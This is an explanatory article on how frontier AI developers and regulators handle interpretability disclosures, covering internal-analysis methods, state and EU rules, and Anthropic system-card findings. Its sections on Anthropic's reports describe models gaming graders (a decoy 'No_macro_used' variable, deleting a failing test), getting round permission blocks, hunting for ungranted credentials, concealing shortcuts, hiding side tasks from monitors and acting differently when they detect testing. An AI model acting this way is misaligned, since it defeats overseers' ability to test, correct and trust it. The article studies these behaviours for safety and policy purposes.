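# Standardised interpretability disclosures in frontier AI safety frameworks: content, comparability and verification

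## Safety frameworks, system cards and the methods for looking inside a model

An interpretability disclosure is an AI developer's report on what its researchers found when they examined a model's internal computations. A full one would also cover which analyses they ran, how well the methods work and what remains unexplained. Such reports make up a small part of the safety documents that frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now publish or file with regulators. Those documents mostly describe how models behaved when testers gave them questions and tasks. Some developers also report on a model's internals, in whatever form they choose, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether the law should require more.

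The models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. When a user sends in text, the model turns it into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms these layer by layer until the last layer produces the next piece of the answer. Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers, but knowing what they mean is much harder because nobody wrote them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They use *interpretability* for the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, and *mechanistic interpretability* for the branch that studies a model's internal mechanisms.

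### Policies, model reports and confidential filings

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer sets out in advance which severe risks it watches for (help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model that escapes its developer's control), how it tests for them, what safeguards a model needs once its capabilities pass a given threshold, and who decides on release. It applies to every frontier model the developer builds until the policy is revised. When the developer releases a model, it publishes a system card for that model, which reports the results of the tests it committed to in the framework.

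Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, is voluntary, and states what the company takes to be best practice. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before California's AI safety law took effect in January 2026, exists to satisfy that law and other regulation. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model. How binding a statement about model internals is therefore depends on which document it appears in. A company can drop a commitment in a voluntary policy at any time. If the commitment is in the compliance framework, California can seek a fine when the company ignores it, unless the company has first amended the framework and published its reasons. A finding in a system card does not commit the company to any further action, but the company is accountable for its truth.

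Some reports never reach the public. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models not yet released to customers. In the European Union, developers send their fullest document to the regulator. A published system card can therefore omit a finding about a model's internals, even one that a government holds.

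### Why tests of behaviour may not settle a safety question

In a behavioural test, testers control the input and score the output without examining the model's internals. This is enough for many questions. If a model guides a tester through a working cyberattack, it has that capability, whatever its internals look like. Behavioural tests are less conclusive when the results are reassuring.

Suppose testers give two models access to a company's files and an easy way to delete the log of their own actions. Both models leave the log alone in all 1,000 trials. Training has given one of them a general disposition to leave such records intact. The other's good behaviour depends on an internal signal that the situation looks like a test, and without that signal it deletes the log. Further trials will distinguish the two models only if some of them happen to lack whatever triggers the signal, and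 the testers do not know what that is.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Barez and colleagues cite the work to support their claim that the usual behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to provoke failures), fail against deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, so their result does not show how often ordinary training would produce it.

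Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the problem more acute because the hidden condition is then the test itself. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guidance for developers of the most capable models, counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and under-performs, and calls for testing techniques that minimise this risk. Sometimes the model remarks, in the reasoning it writes out before answering, that the scenario looks artificial. The recognition may also leave no trace in the text, in which case the obvious place left to look is the model's activations.

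None of this shows that looking inside a model will work. Barez and colleagues, who are not opposed to this research, think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### What researchers can do with weights and activations

One invented example can illustrate all the main methods. A user asks a model, "Which river flows through the capital of France?", and it answers, "The Seine." Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "Paris". If the model works out the answer in two steps, from France to Paris and from Paris to the river, its intermediate activations should contain something that represents Paris. But it could give the same answer by recalling a memorised link between France, capitals, rivers and the Seine.

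A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on a few thousand questions, some involving Paris and some involving other cities, record the activations at a chosen layer, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on questions it has not seen. Early studies, as Barez and colleagues recount, tested whether probes could extract a sentence's length or syntactic categories from a layer's activations. In safety work the labels might be "honest" and "deceptive". A successful probe supports the claim that the property is readable from the activations, on data similar to its training data. It can also succeed for the wrong reason, since if every Paris question in the set mentions France, the probe may have learned to detect France.

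**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The motive for it is that single units in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so that inspecting them one at a time is confusing. The SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

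x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction in activation space, and each *f* is how strongly that direction is present on a given input. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing *x* accurately and penalises it for using many entries at once, so nearly all the *f* values are zero on any one input. Researchers call the entries features, and name each one by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. A feature that is strongest on mentions of the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, and on the question about the river, would probably be labelled "Paris".

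According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. An SAE provides a set of candidate features. Each feature's label is a guess about what its examples have in common, and the sum of the features never reproduces *x* exactly, so the dictionary always misses part of the activation. Retraining the same SAE from a different random starting point can also produce different features.

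An **attribution graph** maps how a model got from one active feature to another on a single prompt, which a list of active features does not show. Its nodes are features, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. For the river question, the graph might run from "France" and "capital" to "Paris", and from "Paris" and "river" to "Seine". It might also contain an arrow straight from "France" to "Seine", in which case the two-step and direct explanations would both be partly right. A graph supports a hypothesis about how the model computed its answer to that one prompt. Researchers commonly draw the graph from a replacement model, which imitates the original but is easier to interpret. The arrows then describe the original only as far as the imitation is accurate.

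**Steering** changes a model's activations as it runs, whereas the methods described so far only observe them. While the model is working on the river question, a researcher subtracts the direction for Paris from the activations and adds the one for Vienna, at a chosen strength. If the answer changes to "the Danube", the researcher has much better evidence that this part of the activation drives the answer. In safety testing, researchers can weaken whatever marks a situation as a test, run the test again, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Steering supports a causal claim, but a strong enough change can force activations into ranges they never reach in normal use, where the model's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily works.

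**Tools that describe activations in words.** The simplest, the logit lens, takes activations from the middle of the network, treats them as the final ones, and prints the words they favour. For the river question, "Paris" might head the list. Later tools feed the activations to a language model, which describes what they contain. *Patchscopes* uses the same model with a different prompt, while *LatentQA* first fine-tunes a model for the task. The results are quick and easy to read, so they are good for generating leads. But a language model can produce a fluent and plausible description of almost anything. It may print "Paris" because it has inferred for itself what a question about the French capital would involve. A finding from such a tool therefore needs to be confirmed by another method.

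For disclosure, the most important distinction across all of these methods is between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses. A probe may recover sentence length almost perfectly from a model that translates French, for example, even if the translations don't depend on it at all. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene. One way, called amnesic probing, is to erase the information from the activations and check whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues remark that the field still has to think carefully about what anyone can conclude from presence alone.

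Probe results on evaluation awareness are easy to misinterpret. Test scenarios differ from ordinary use in style, topic and length, and a large model's activations will reflect such differences, so a probe can very likely tell the two apart. A statement in a system card that a model "represents" being tested could therefore mean that a classifier separates two sets of text, or that the model behaves differently because of what it has detected. Only the second undermines the test results, and a probe alone cannot establish it. If researchers erase the information and the model's behaviour does not change, that does not rule out the second meaning, because the model may hold the same information in several places and the researchers may have erased only one copy.

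### What the rules in force require

California, New York and the European Union have rules that require, or will soon require, frontier developers to publish or file safety documents. None of the duties in California's statute, New York's statute or the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice mentions interpretability or requires developers to report an analysis of model internals, but each text leaves room for such reporting.

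*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. The report must include a website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must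 also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The statute does not contain the words "interpretability" or "activations". It defines weights, addresses securing them against theft, and provides that their theft or alteration can be a reportable incident. It also requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer in order to subvert its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, this definition depends on what the model does, so a developer would not have to report deception that a probe detected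 in the activations if the model had not acted deceptively.

Under California's law, large developers choose whether to include internal analysis in their safety frameworks. A developer that includes it must then comply with the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and must summarise any resulting catastrophic-risk assessment in its transparency report. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections list headings without specifying a format. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the bargain behind this approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check the claims. The report says that how detailed the frameworks should be is one of the choices California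 faces as it implements the law.

**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill as introduced, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one that closely follows California's, including the list of ten subjects and the acceptance of system cards. It asks for somewhat more in places. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. As in California, developers send summaries of internal-use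 risk to the state in confidence, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that current official guidance sets quarterly deadlines for them. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November.

New York's text, like California's, does not mention model internals. Unlike California's, the New York State Assembly bill lets the office in charge consider further reporting or publication requirements where it determines that these would promote safety and transparency. On its face, that power could cover interpretability disclosures without another vote of the legislature.

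**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers can show compliance by following its voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The July 2025 text of the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A developer that signs up writes a framework and, for its models, a Model Report, and gives both to the AI Office, the Commission body in charge.

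The Model Report goes well beyond what the American statutes require. Samwald and colleagues ask for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, all evaluation results that bear on the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Developers publish a summary without commercially sensitive material, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

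Three passages in the chapter come close to requiring disclosures about a model's internals without doing so. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations. The chapter lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of risk that developers should consider. The glossary says that one way to show an evaluation is sound is to use techniques that increase transparency, such as reasoning traces that are representative of the model's "inner workings". The chapter also requires a description of the model's architecture, but this covers the structure the developer designed and not what the model learned in training.

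The AI Office could still receive findings about a model's internals through two reporting duties. The Model Report must describe the access that evaluation teams had, so the office should be able to see whether any team could examine activations. The report must also contain every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks, which would seem to include results from any probes or steering the developer relied on in its evaluations.

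It is less clear whether a signatory may skip such work altogether. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and define the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research. Their examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming and model organisms (models with a deliberately planted flaw), but no method of internal analysis. The list is not exhaustive, so a regulator could one day argue that a serious test for deception must examine the model's activations. That argument would depend on whether the methods for examining them are good enough.

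## What developers now report about the inside of their models

Anthropic has reported on the internals of its models in its system cards since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though no law or code requires it to. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness. Researchers estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and they suppress the internal signs of that recognition to see whether the model then behaves worse. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, they also scanned large numbers of training transcripts for suspicious internal activity and examined the model's internal activity while it took destructive actions.

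These cards describe only Anthropic's practice, so they don't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI report about their models' internals. Anthropic's methods also change from card to card. The account below is fullest for the models up to Mythos Preview. Some details may have changed since then, as Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and another for Opus 5.5 in September.

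### Suppressing the signs of a test

To suppress the signs of a test, Anthropic's researchers first need a direction that represents them. They write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they describe a test. One prompt might present the model as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other might present it as simply having a conversation. The researchers record the activations on each and subtract:

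v = a(test) − a(no test)

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space that should stand for "this is a test". They then put the model through its usual safety tests while subtracting a multiple of *v* from its activations:

a′ = a − s·v

If misbehaviour rises, the model's good conduct in the ordinary tests may have depended partly on recognising them as tests. The strength *s* has to stay small. For Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers subtracted a vector a quarter as long as the average activation at the model's middle layer, which was about the largest they could use before strange outputs became noticeable.

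Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that suppressing directions linked to evaluation awareness in the earlier Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention testing less often and moderately raised its rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. The researchers repeated the experiment on Opus 4.5 with several such directions and some sparse autoencoder features. Their main test was an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model through many invented situations and an AI grader scores the transcripts. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly, but it also rose, by less, when the researchers suppressed randomly chosen features as a control. Anthropic concludes that some of the effect, though probably not all of it, came from disturbing the model at all rather than from reducing its evaluation awareness.

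The other Opus 4.5 results were mixed. The model's behaviour did not change in two scenarios that tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Blackmail rose slightly under some of the interventions but not under the random ones. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation in deceiving users, several directions made the model's behaviour worse, some made it better, and random ones sometimes changed the scores as much. Suppression had no significant effect on biology questions, so the experiment gave no sign that the model was hiding what it knew. Anthropic judged the influence of evaluation awareness to be noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, but it acknowledged using somewhat different directions and tests for the two models, so even this comparison between one company's successive models came down to judgement.

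Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a revised version of this experiment. The researchers now intervened at every layer, at a lower nominal strength, and built their random controls from pairs of innocuous sentences about trains arriving and leaving. Of four directions meant to capture evaluation awareness, one that contrasts testing with conversation raised misaligned behaviour moderately, while the other three and the random controls had much smaller effects. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing stayed near zero throughout.

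That increase has at least two possible explanations, and Anthropic gives both. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than it was in the audits. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a misuse attempt, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in deployment. Suppression would produce a rise in either case, so this experiment can't distinguish between them. Doing so would require knowing whether real misuse attempts trigger the same internal signal.

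The suppression was also incomplete. Anthropic checked it on the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. It sampled 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the unmodified model was aware very often. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's remarks about testing and substantially reduced its unspoken awareness, but a fair amount remained. The any-of-50 rule would inflate the measured rates of awareness if the oracle makes even rare mistakes. If it wrongly mentioned an evaluation on 1% of tokens, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of responses from a model with no awareness.

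In tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions, which corresponded to recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour again rose moderately, with the largest effect again on cooperation with misuse, but it stayed below the level of the unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but only because of small shifts in graders' ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception even after suppression.

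Opus 4.7, the next model in the series, may have behaved differently. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's card, reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than in prior models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. If this is right, it is the most worrying result in the series, since suppression had barely changed deception in Mythos Preview. But the summary doesn't say how large the increase was, and, as with Opus 4.5, interpreting it also requires knowing the size of the effect under random controls. The summary adds that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section to review, and broadly agreed with its comments, which mentioned time pressure and open questions about the evaluation-awareness results.

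### Measuring awareness that the model does not mention

Suppression is used to examine whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Mythos Preview's card has the most detailed figures on the separate question of how often a model recognises a test.

Anthropic began with transcripts from its behavioural audit and removed those in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. At the start of each of the model's turns, the researchers applied an activation verbaliser, Anthropic's new name for its activation oracle. An AI grader then looked for signs of awareness in the verbaliser's output and, separately, in the model's own text. Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness in some form, most of which did not appear in the model's own text.

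In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. In its written reasoning, it discussed nuclear proliferation as a real danger, while the verbaliser produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

The headline figure for unspoken awareness of evaluation depends heavily on the unit of counting, even within the same set of tests. Anthropic found such awareness in 7.6% of turns. Of separate conversations, 71.3% showed none, so nearly 29% showed some. Most complete investigations, each of which can contain many conversations, showed some awareness, although a few of these ended in a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly. Anthropic reports all three results, but a developer could choose a reassuring or an alarming one without misreporting anything.

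As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 transcripts of employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Seven of the roughly 2,700 turns (about 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. This suggests that false alarms are rare in routine programming, but coding sessions are a poor match for the audits, which deal with shutdowns, crimes and dangerous secrets. Anthropic concedes that spurious awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A better control would use real conversations on equally fraught subjects, if a developer could find enough of them and get permission to use them.

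The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's verdicts, which makes it harder to rely on either tool. Anthropic therefore chose its four illustrative examples, including the uranium case, from transcripts that both methods had flagged. This agreement makes those four examples more credible but adds little support for the 7.6% figure, which rests largely on the verbaliser. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the card that the verbaliser may invent details, but regards repeated mentions of one concept as solid evidence that the concept is present.

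Rates were particularly high in some scenarios, including those where the model was threatened with shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in high-stakes situations. The researchers saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others.

Later cards continue the measurements. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, which the models did not always put into words. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's May 2026 card, notes that the model mentioned testing more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, although data from Petri, another auditing tool, suggested the opposite.

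### Scanning training for unusual activity

During the later stages of training, a model attempts far more tasks than people can review. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used internal features to choose which attempts to look at. Anthropic had applied the technique before, but never at this scale.

The researchers started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). An automated pipeline generated contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find sparse autoencoder features that corresponded to each concept. The researchers then periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if any of these values fell in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts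 into clusters, and the pipeline discarded uninteresting clusters, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining clusters.

Three episodes illustrate what the scan found. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser, concluded that it could not, and opened a command line by another route. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so. In the third, the task involved deleting files, but a bug left the training environment without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while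 it considered doing so.

Anthropic worried that rewarding the last episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral. The company says it sometimes fixed training problems that the scan revealed. It never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid triggering the detector.

The scan seems to work as a way of finding transcripts to read, but the card supports no estimate of how common such behaviour was. Because the threshold is set at the 99th percentile, each feature will flag about 1,000 transcripts in every 100,000 if the sample resembles the calibration set, even when the model never misbehaves. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts it sampled, how many it flagged or how many of those remained after review, which readers would need to know to judge the scan. Nor does it report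 how much misconduct a random sample of unflagged transcripts contained, which would also help.

The scan examines one transcript at a time. For Opus 4.6, researchers had also compared features across checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training) and manually examined those that changed most. Features for factual accuracy and uncertainty grew stronger on tests of honesty, and features about AIs in science fiction grew weaker on scenarios such as blackmail. Anthropic saw no particularly concerning pattern. The same analysis can reveal unwelcome changes, as it had with Sonnet 4.5, where it showed a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests.

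### Explaining particular misbehaviour

The most persuasive internal finding in these cards concerns a geometry problem, and it has independent confirmation that few findings about a model's internals have. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48, expressing growing exasperation. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the question. The activation oracle, applied to the question, produced text about 48 being the standard answer. Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48. Anthropic knew independently that the answer key was wrong and that training had rewarded 48, which would explain the memorisation.

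For Mythos Preview, Anthropic investigated destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. It cut off real transcripts from internal use just before the destructive step, then had the model continue each one many times while steering its activations. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits like caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. Anthropic calls the emotional effects somewhat unexpected and suspects that negative states make the model deliberate more before acting.

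Another experiment showed that a feature's label can mislead. In one episode, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Moderately strengthening the feature made the model search less, because it began to refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model never considered the idea and did the task by ordinary means. So a report that an "unsafe code" feature was active during a task does not show whether the feature was promoting or suppressing the unsafe behaviour.

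Summaries in system cards can lose distinctions made in the detailed accounts. The post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage about several episodes, in one of which the model tried to get around a block on elevated permissions. According to the passage, the internal evidence shows that early versions of the model were aware their actions were deceptive. In the detailed account of what appears to be the same episode, the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention of a check but did not show that the model thought it was wrong. The evidence of awareness is stronger in two other cases, where early versions took a forbidden or unintended shortcut and then concealed it. Anthropic has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

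The researchers also tried to use the model's internals to explain why some kinds of misconduct had become more frequent during training, but largely failed. The causal effects of individual features kept changing as training went on. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for the commands in question worked better, finding examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, since it chose its own format and could easily have left it out.

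### Reports on written reasoning

System cards also report on the reasoning that models write before they answer. This text can be very informative, but it is output. Reading it doesn't require access to the weights, and it contains only what the model wrote. When developers report that a model's reasoning has become easier or harder to monitor, they are describing how much a reader can learn from the text, not what the activations contain.

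A model's written reasoning does not always reveal what the model is doing. Partly trained versions of Opus 4.5 gave unfaithful or deceptive reasoning on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions in training. Anthropic reports that the model typically settled on one answer in its reasoning and then submitted another, probably because it had recognised the question. In a separate test, Anthropic instructs a model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time. Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time, although Anthropic reports that its reasoning was perfectly legible.

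Anthropic has also tested whether the model's written reasoning contains a hidden code. Researchers trained one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.6, and a second copy on paraphrases of them. If the exact wording had carried secret information, paraphrasing would have removed it, and the second copy should have done worse on competition mathematics. The two performed about equally, which is decent evidence against a code, at least in mathematics. The test did not cover reasoning that the model never writes down, a gap that *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside reader's critique, also raises about a later model.

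Two training episodes from Mythos Preview show what activations might add. In one, the task forbade macros (small automated scripts), but the model used them anyway and inserted a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, that the program did not need. The model's text did not mention a grader, but the verbaliser's output described the variable as a trick to mislead one. In the other episode, the model deleted a test file that its own change had broken, and the verbaliser's output mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features did not support that reading. Anthropic favours the verbaliser's reading and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That could well be true, but the researchers did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

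Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. If the trend continues, reports on internals will matter more, because the reasoning text will be less useful for checking them.

### What Anthropic's reports include and omit

The table lists the main analyses of evaluation awareness and the training scan. "Error rate" means how often the method itself is wrong.

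| Analysis | Method | Sample | Error rate | Baseline | Negative results | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, Opus 4.5 | Contrasting prompts; autoencoder features | Random subset of audit scenarios, plus other tests | Not reported | Random features | Biology and two misconduct tests unchanged | None described |
| Suppression, Opus 4.6 | Contrasting prompts | Slightly earlier version of the audit, plus other tests | Not reported; confidence intervals for behaviour scores | Random sentence pairs | Three of four directions had little effect | None described |
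| Suppression, Mythos Preview | Contrasting prompts | Early model version, slightly different audit scenarios | Not reported; confidence intervals for behaviour scores | Random sentence pairs | Limited effect on deception and power-seeking | None described |
| Unspoken awareness, Mythos Preview | Verbaliser; probe | Audit turns, after filtering | Partial: 0.3% of coding turns flagged | 465 coding transcripts | Probe agreed only weakly with verbaliser | None described |
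| Training scan, Mythos Preview | Autoencoder features | Training transcripts, number not given | Not reported | Calibration set | Discarded clusters, without counts | None described |

Anthropic reports a fair number of baselines and negative results but usually omits error rates. The confidence intervals in the suppression experiments measure uncertainty in the behaviour scores, and would be just as narrow if the direction that researchers labelled "test awareness" represented something else. Anthropic states that it ran every Opus 4.6 evaluation itself unless it names an outside tester, and it names none for these analyses.

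Anthropic studied the internals of several early versions of Mythos Preview, and cautions that the behaviours it illustrates may not fully represent the final version. It believes that destructive actions were much rarer and milder in the final version. Its evidence for this improvement is mostly behavioural, since it did not report repeating the suppression experiment on the finished model.

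## The case for disclosing practice in the developer's own format

Anthropic publishes its findings about model internals voluntarily and decides what to include. Some argue that the law should make such reporting compulsory but leave the content to the developer. A company would have to say how it uses interpretability, but would not have to run any particular test or fill in a standard form.

### Amodei's argument of April 2025

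Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He supports interpretability research and wants researchers to be able to give a finished model the equivalent of an MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). He suggests that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them.

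Even so, Amodei thought it too early for governments to require such scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". The figures in his essay support this view. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those numbers, a review of every known feature would have covered at most about 3% of the total. Researchers had also traced a few circuits, the groups of features a model uses to get from a question to an answer, but only by hand.

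Amodei cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. However, the exercise did not show that a scan would reliably catch a flaw that nobody had planted. A legislator who wanted to mandate a scan would have had to choose a method, specify which version of the model to run it on, and decide how bad a result must be to stop a release.

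Amodei proposed instead requiring companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. He hoped this would start a "race to the top".

In a footnote, he gives another reason for caution about fixed tests, though he does not apply it to regulation. Internal analysis is useful as an independent check because training has not shaped the model to pass it. If a developer trains directly on the results, or consults them too often and adjusts the training each time, the model may learn to pass without becoming safer. A legal duty to pass one named scan would give developers a strong incentive to train in this way. By the same reasoning, readers of a disclosure would want to know how often the developer consulted its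 internal tests during training and what it changed as a result.

Amodei has a stake in whether companies must disclose their interpretability work. Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability, and he says in the essay that the company will try to turn this into a commercial advantage. If every company had to describe its work, those that do the most would benefit from the comparison.

### What Anthropic proposed in July 2025

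In July 2025, Anthropic published a legislative proposal separate from the essay. Neither the two-page text, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, nor the post that introduced it, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), mentions interpretability.

The proposal would apply only to developers of frontier models, which lawmakers would define by some combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic's example cut-offs were around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California later set its revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million.

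Before deploying a model, a covered company would have to write and follow a Secure Development Framework, Anthropic's term for a safety framework. It would address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models that act autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. The framework would have to:

- identify the models it applies to;
- describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability evaluations and mitigations;
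- explain how the company can change the framework;
- name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance;
- describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation.

The company would publish this document on its website, certify that it was complying, and keep copies for at least five years. With each new model or substantial new capability, it would also release a system card summarising its tests, the results and the mitigations its framework required.

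Under the proposal, companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, if they briefly identified and justified each omission. The exemption for confidential business information is broad. A company that hoped to make money from its interpretability methods, as Amodei says Anthropic does, could plausibly use it to withhold much of the detail that outsiders would need to judge those methods.

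Anthropic's proposal would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The attorney general could seek civil penalties, in unspecified amounts, for material violations, and companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. The ban on false statements is partly meant to help employees. Anthropic argues that once lying about compliance is illegal, existing whistleblower protections apply to people who report it.

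Although the text leaves out interpretability, a company that relied on interpretability analysis would presumably have to summarise it in the system card along with its other tests. But a company that did no such analysis could omit the subject, and readers would not know whether it had tried nothing or had tried something and been disappointed by the results. The rule in Amodei's essay would at least make the company address the question. Anthropic does not explain why the two documents differ. It may have preferred general wording, since its announcement warns that evaluation methods "become outdated within months".

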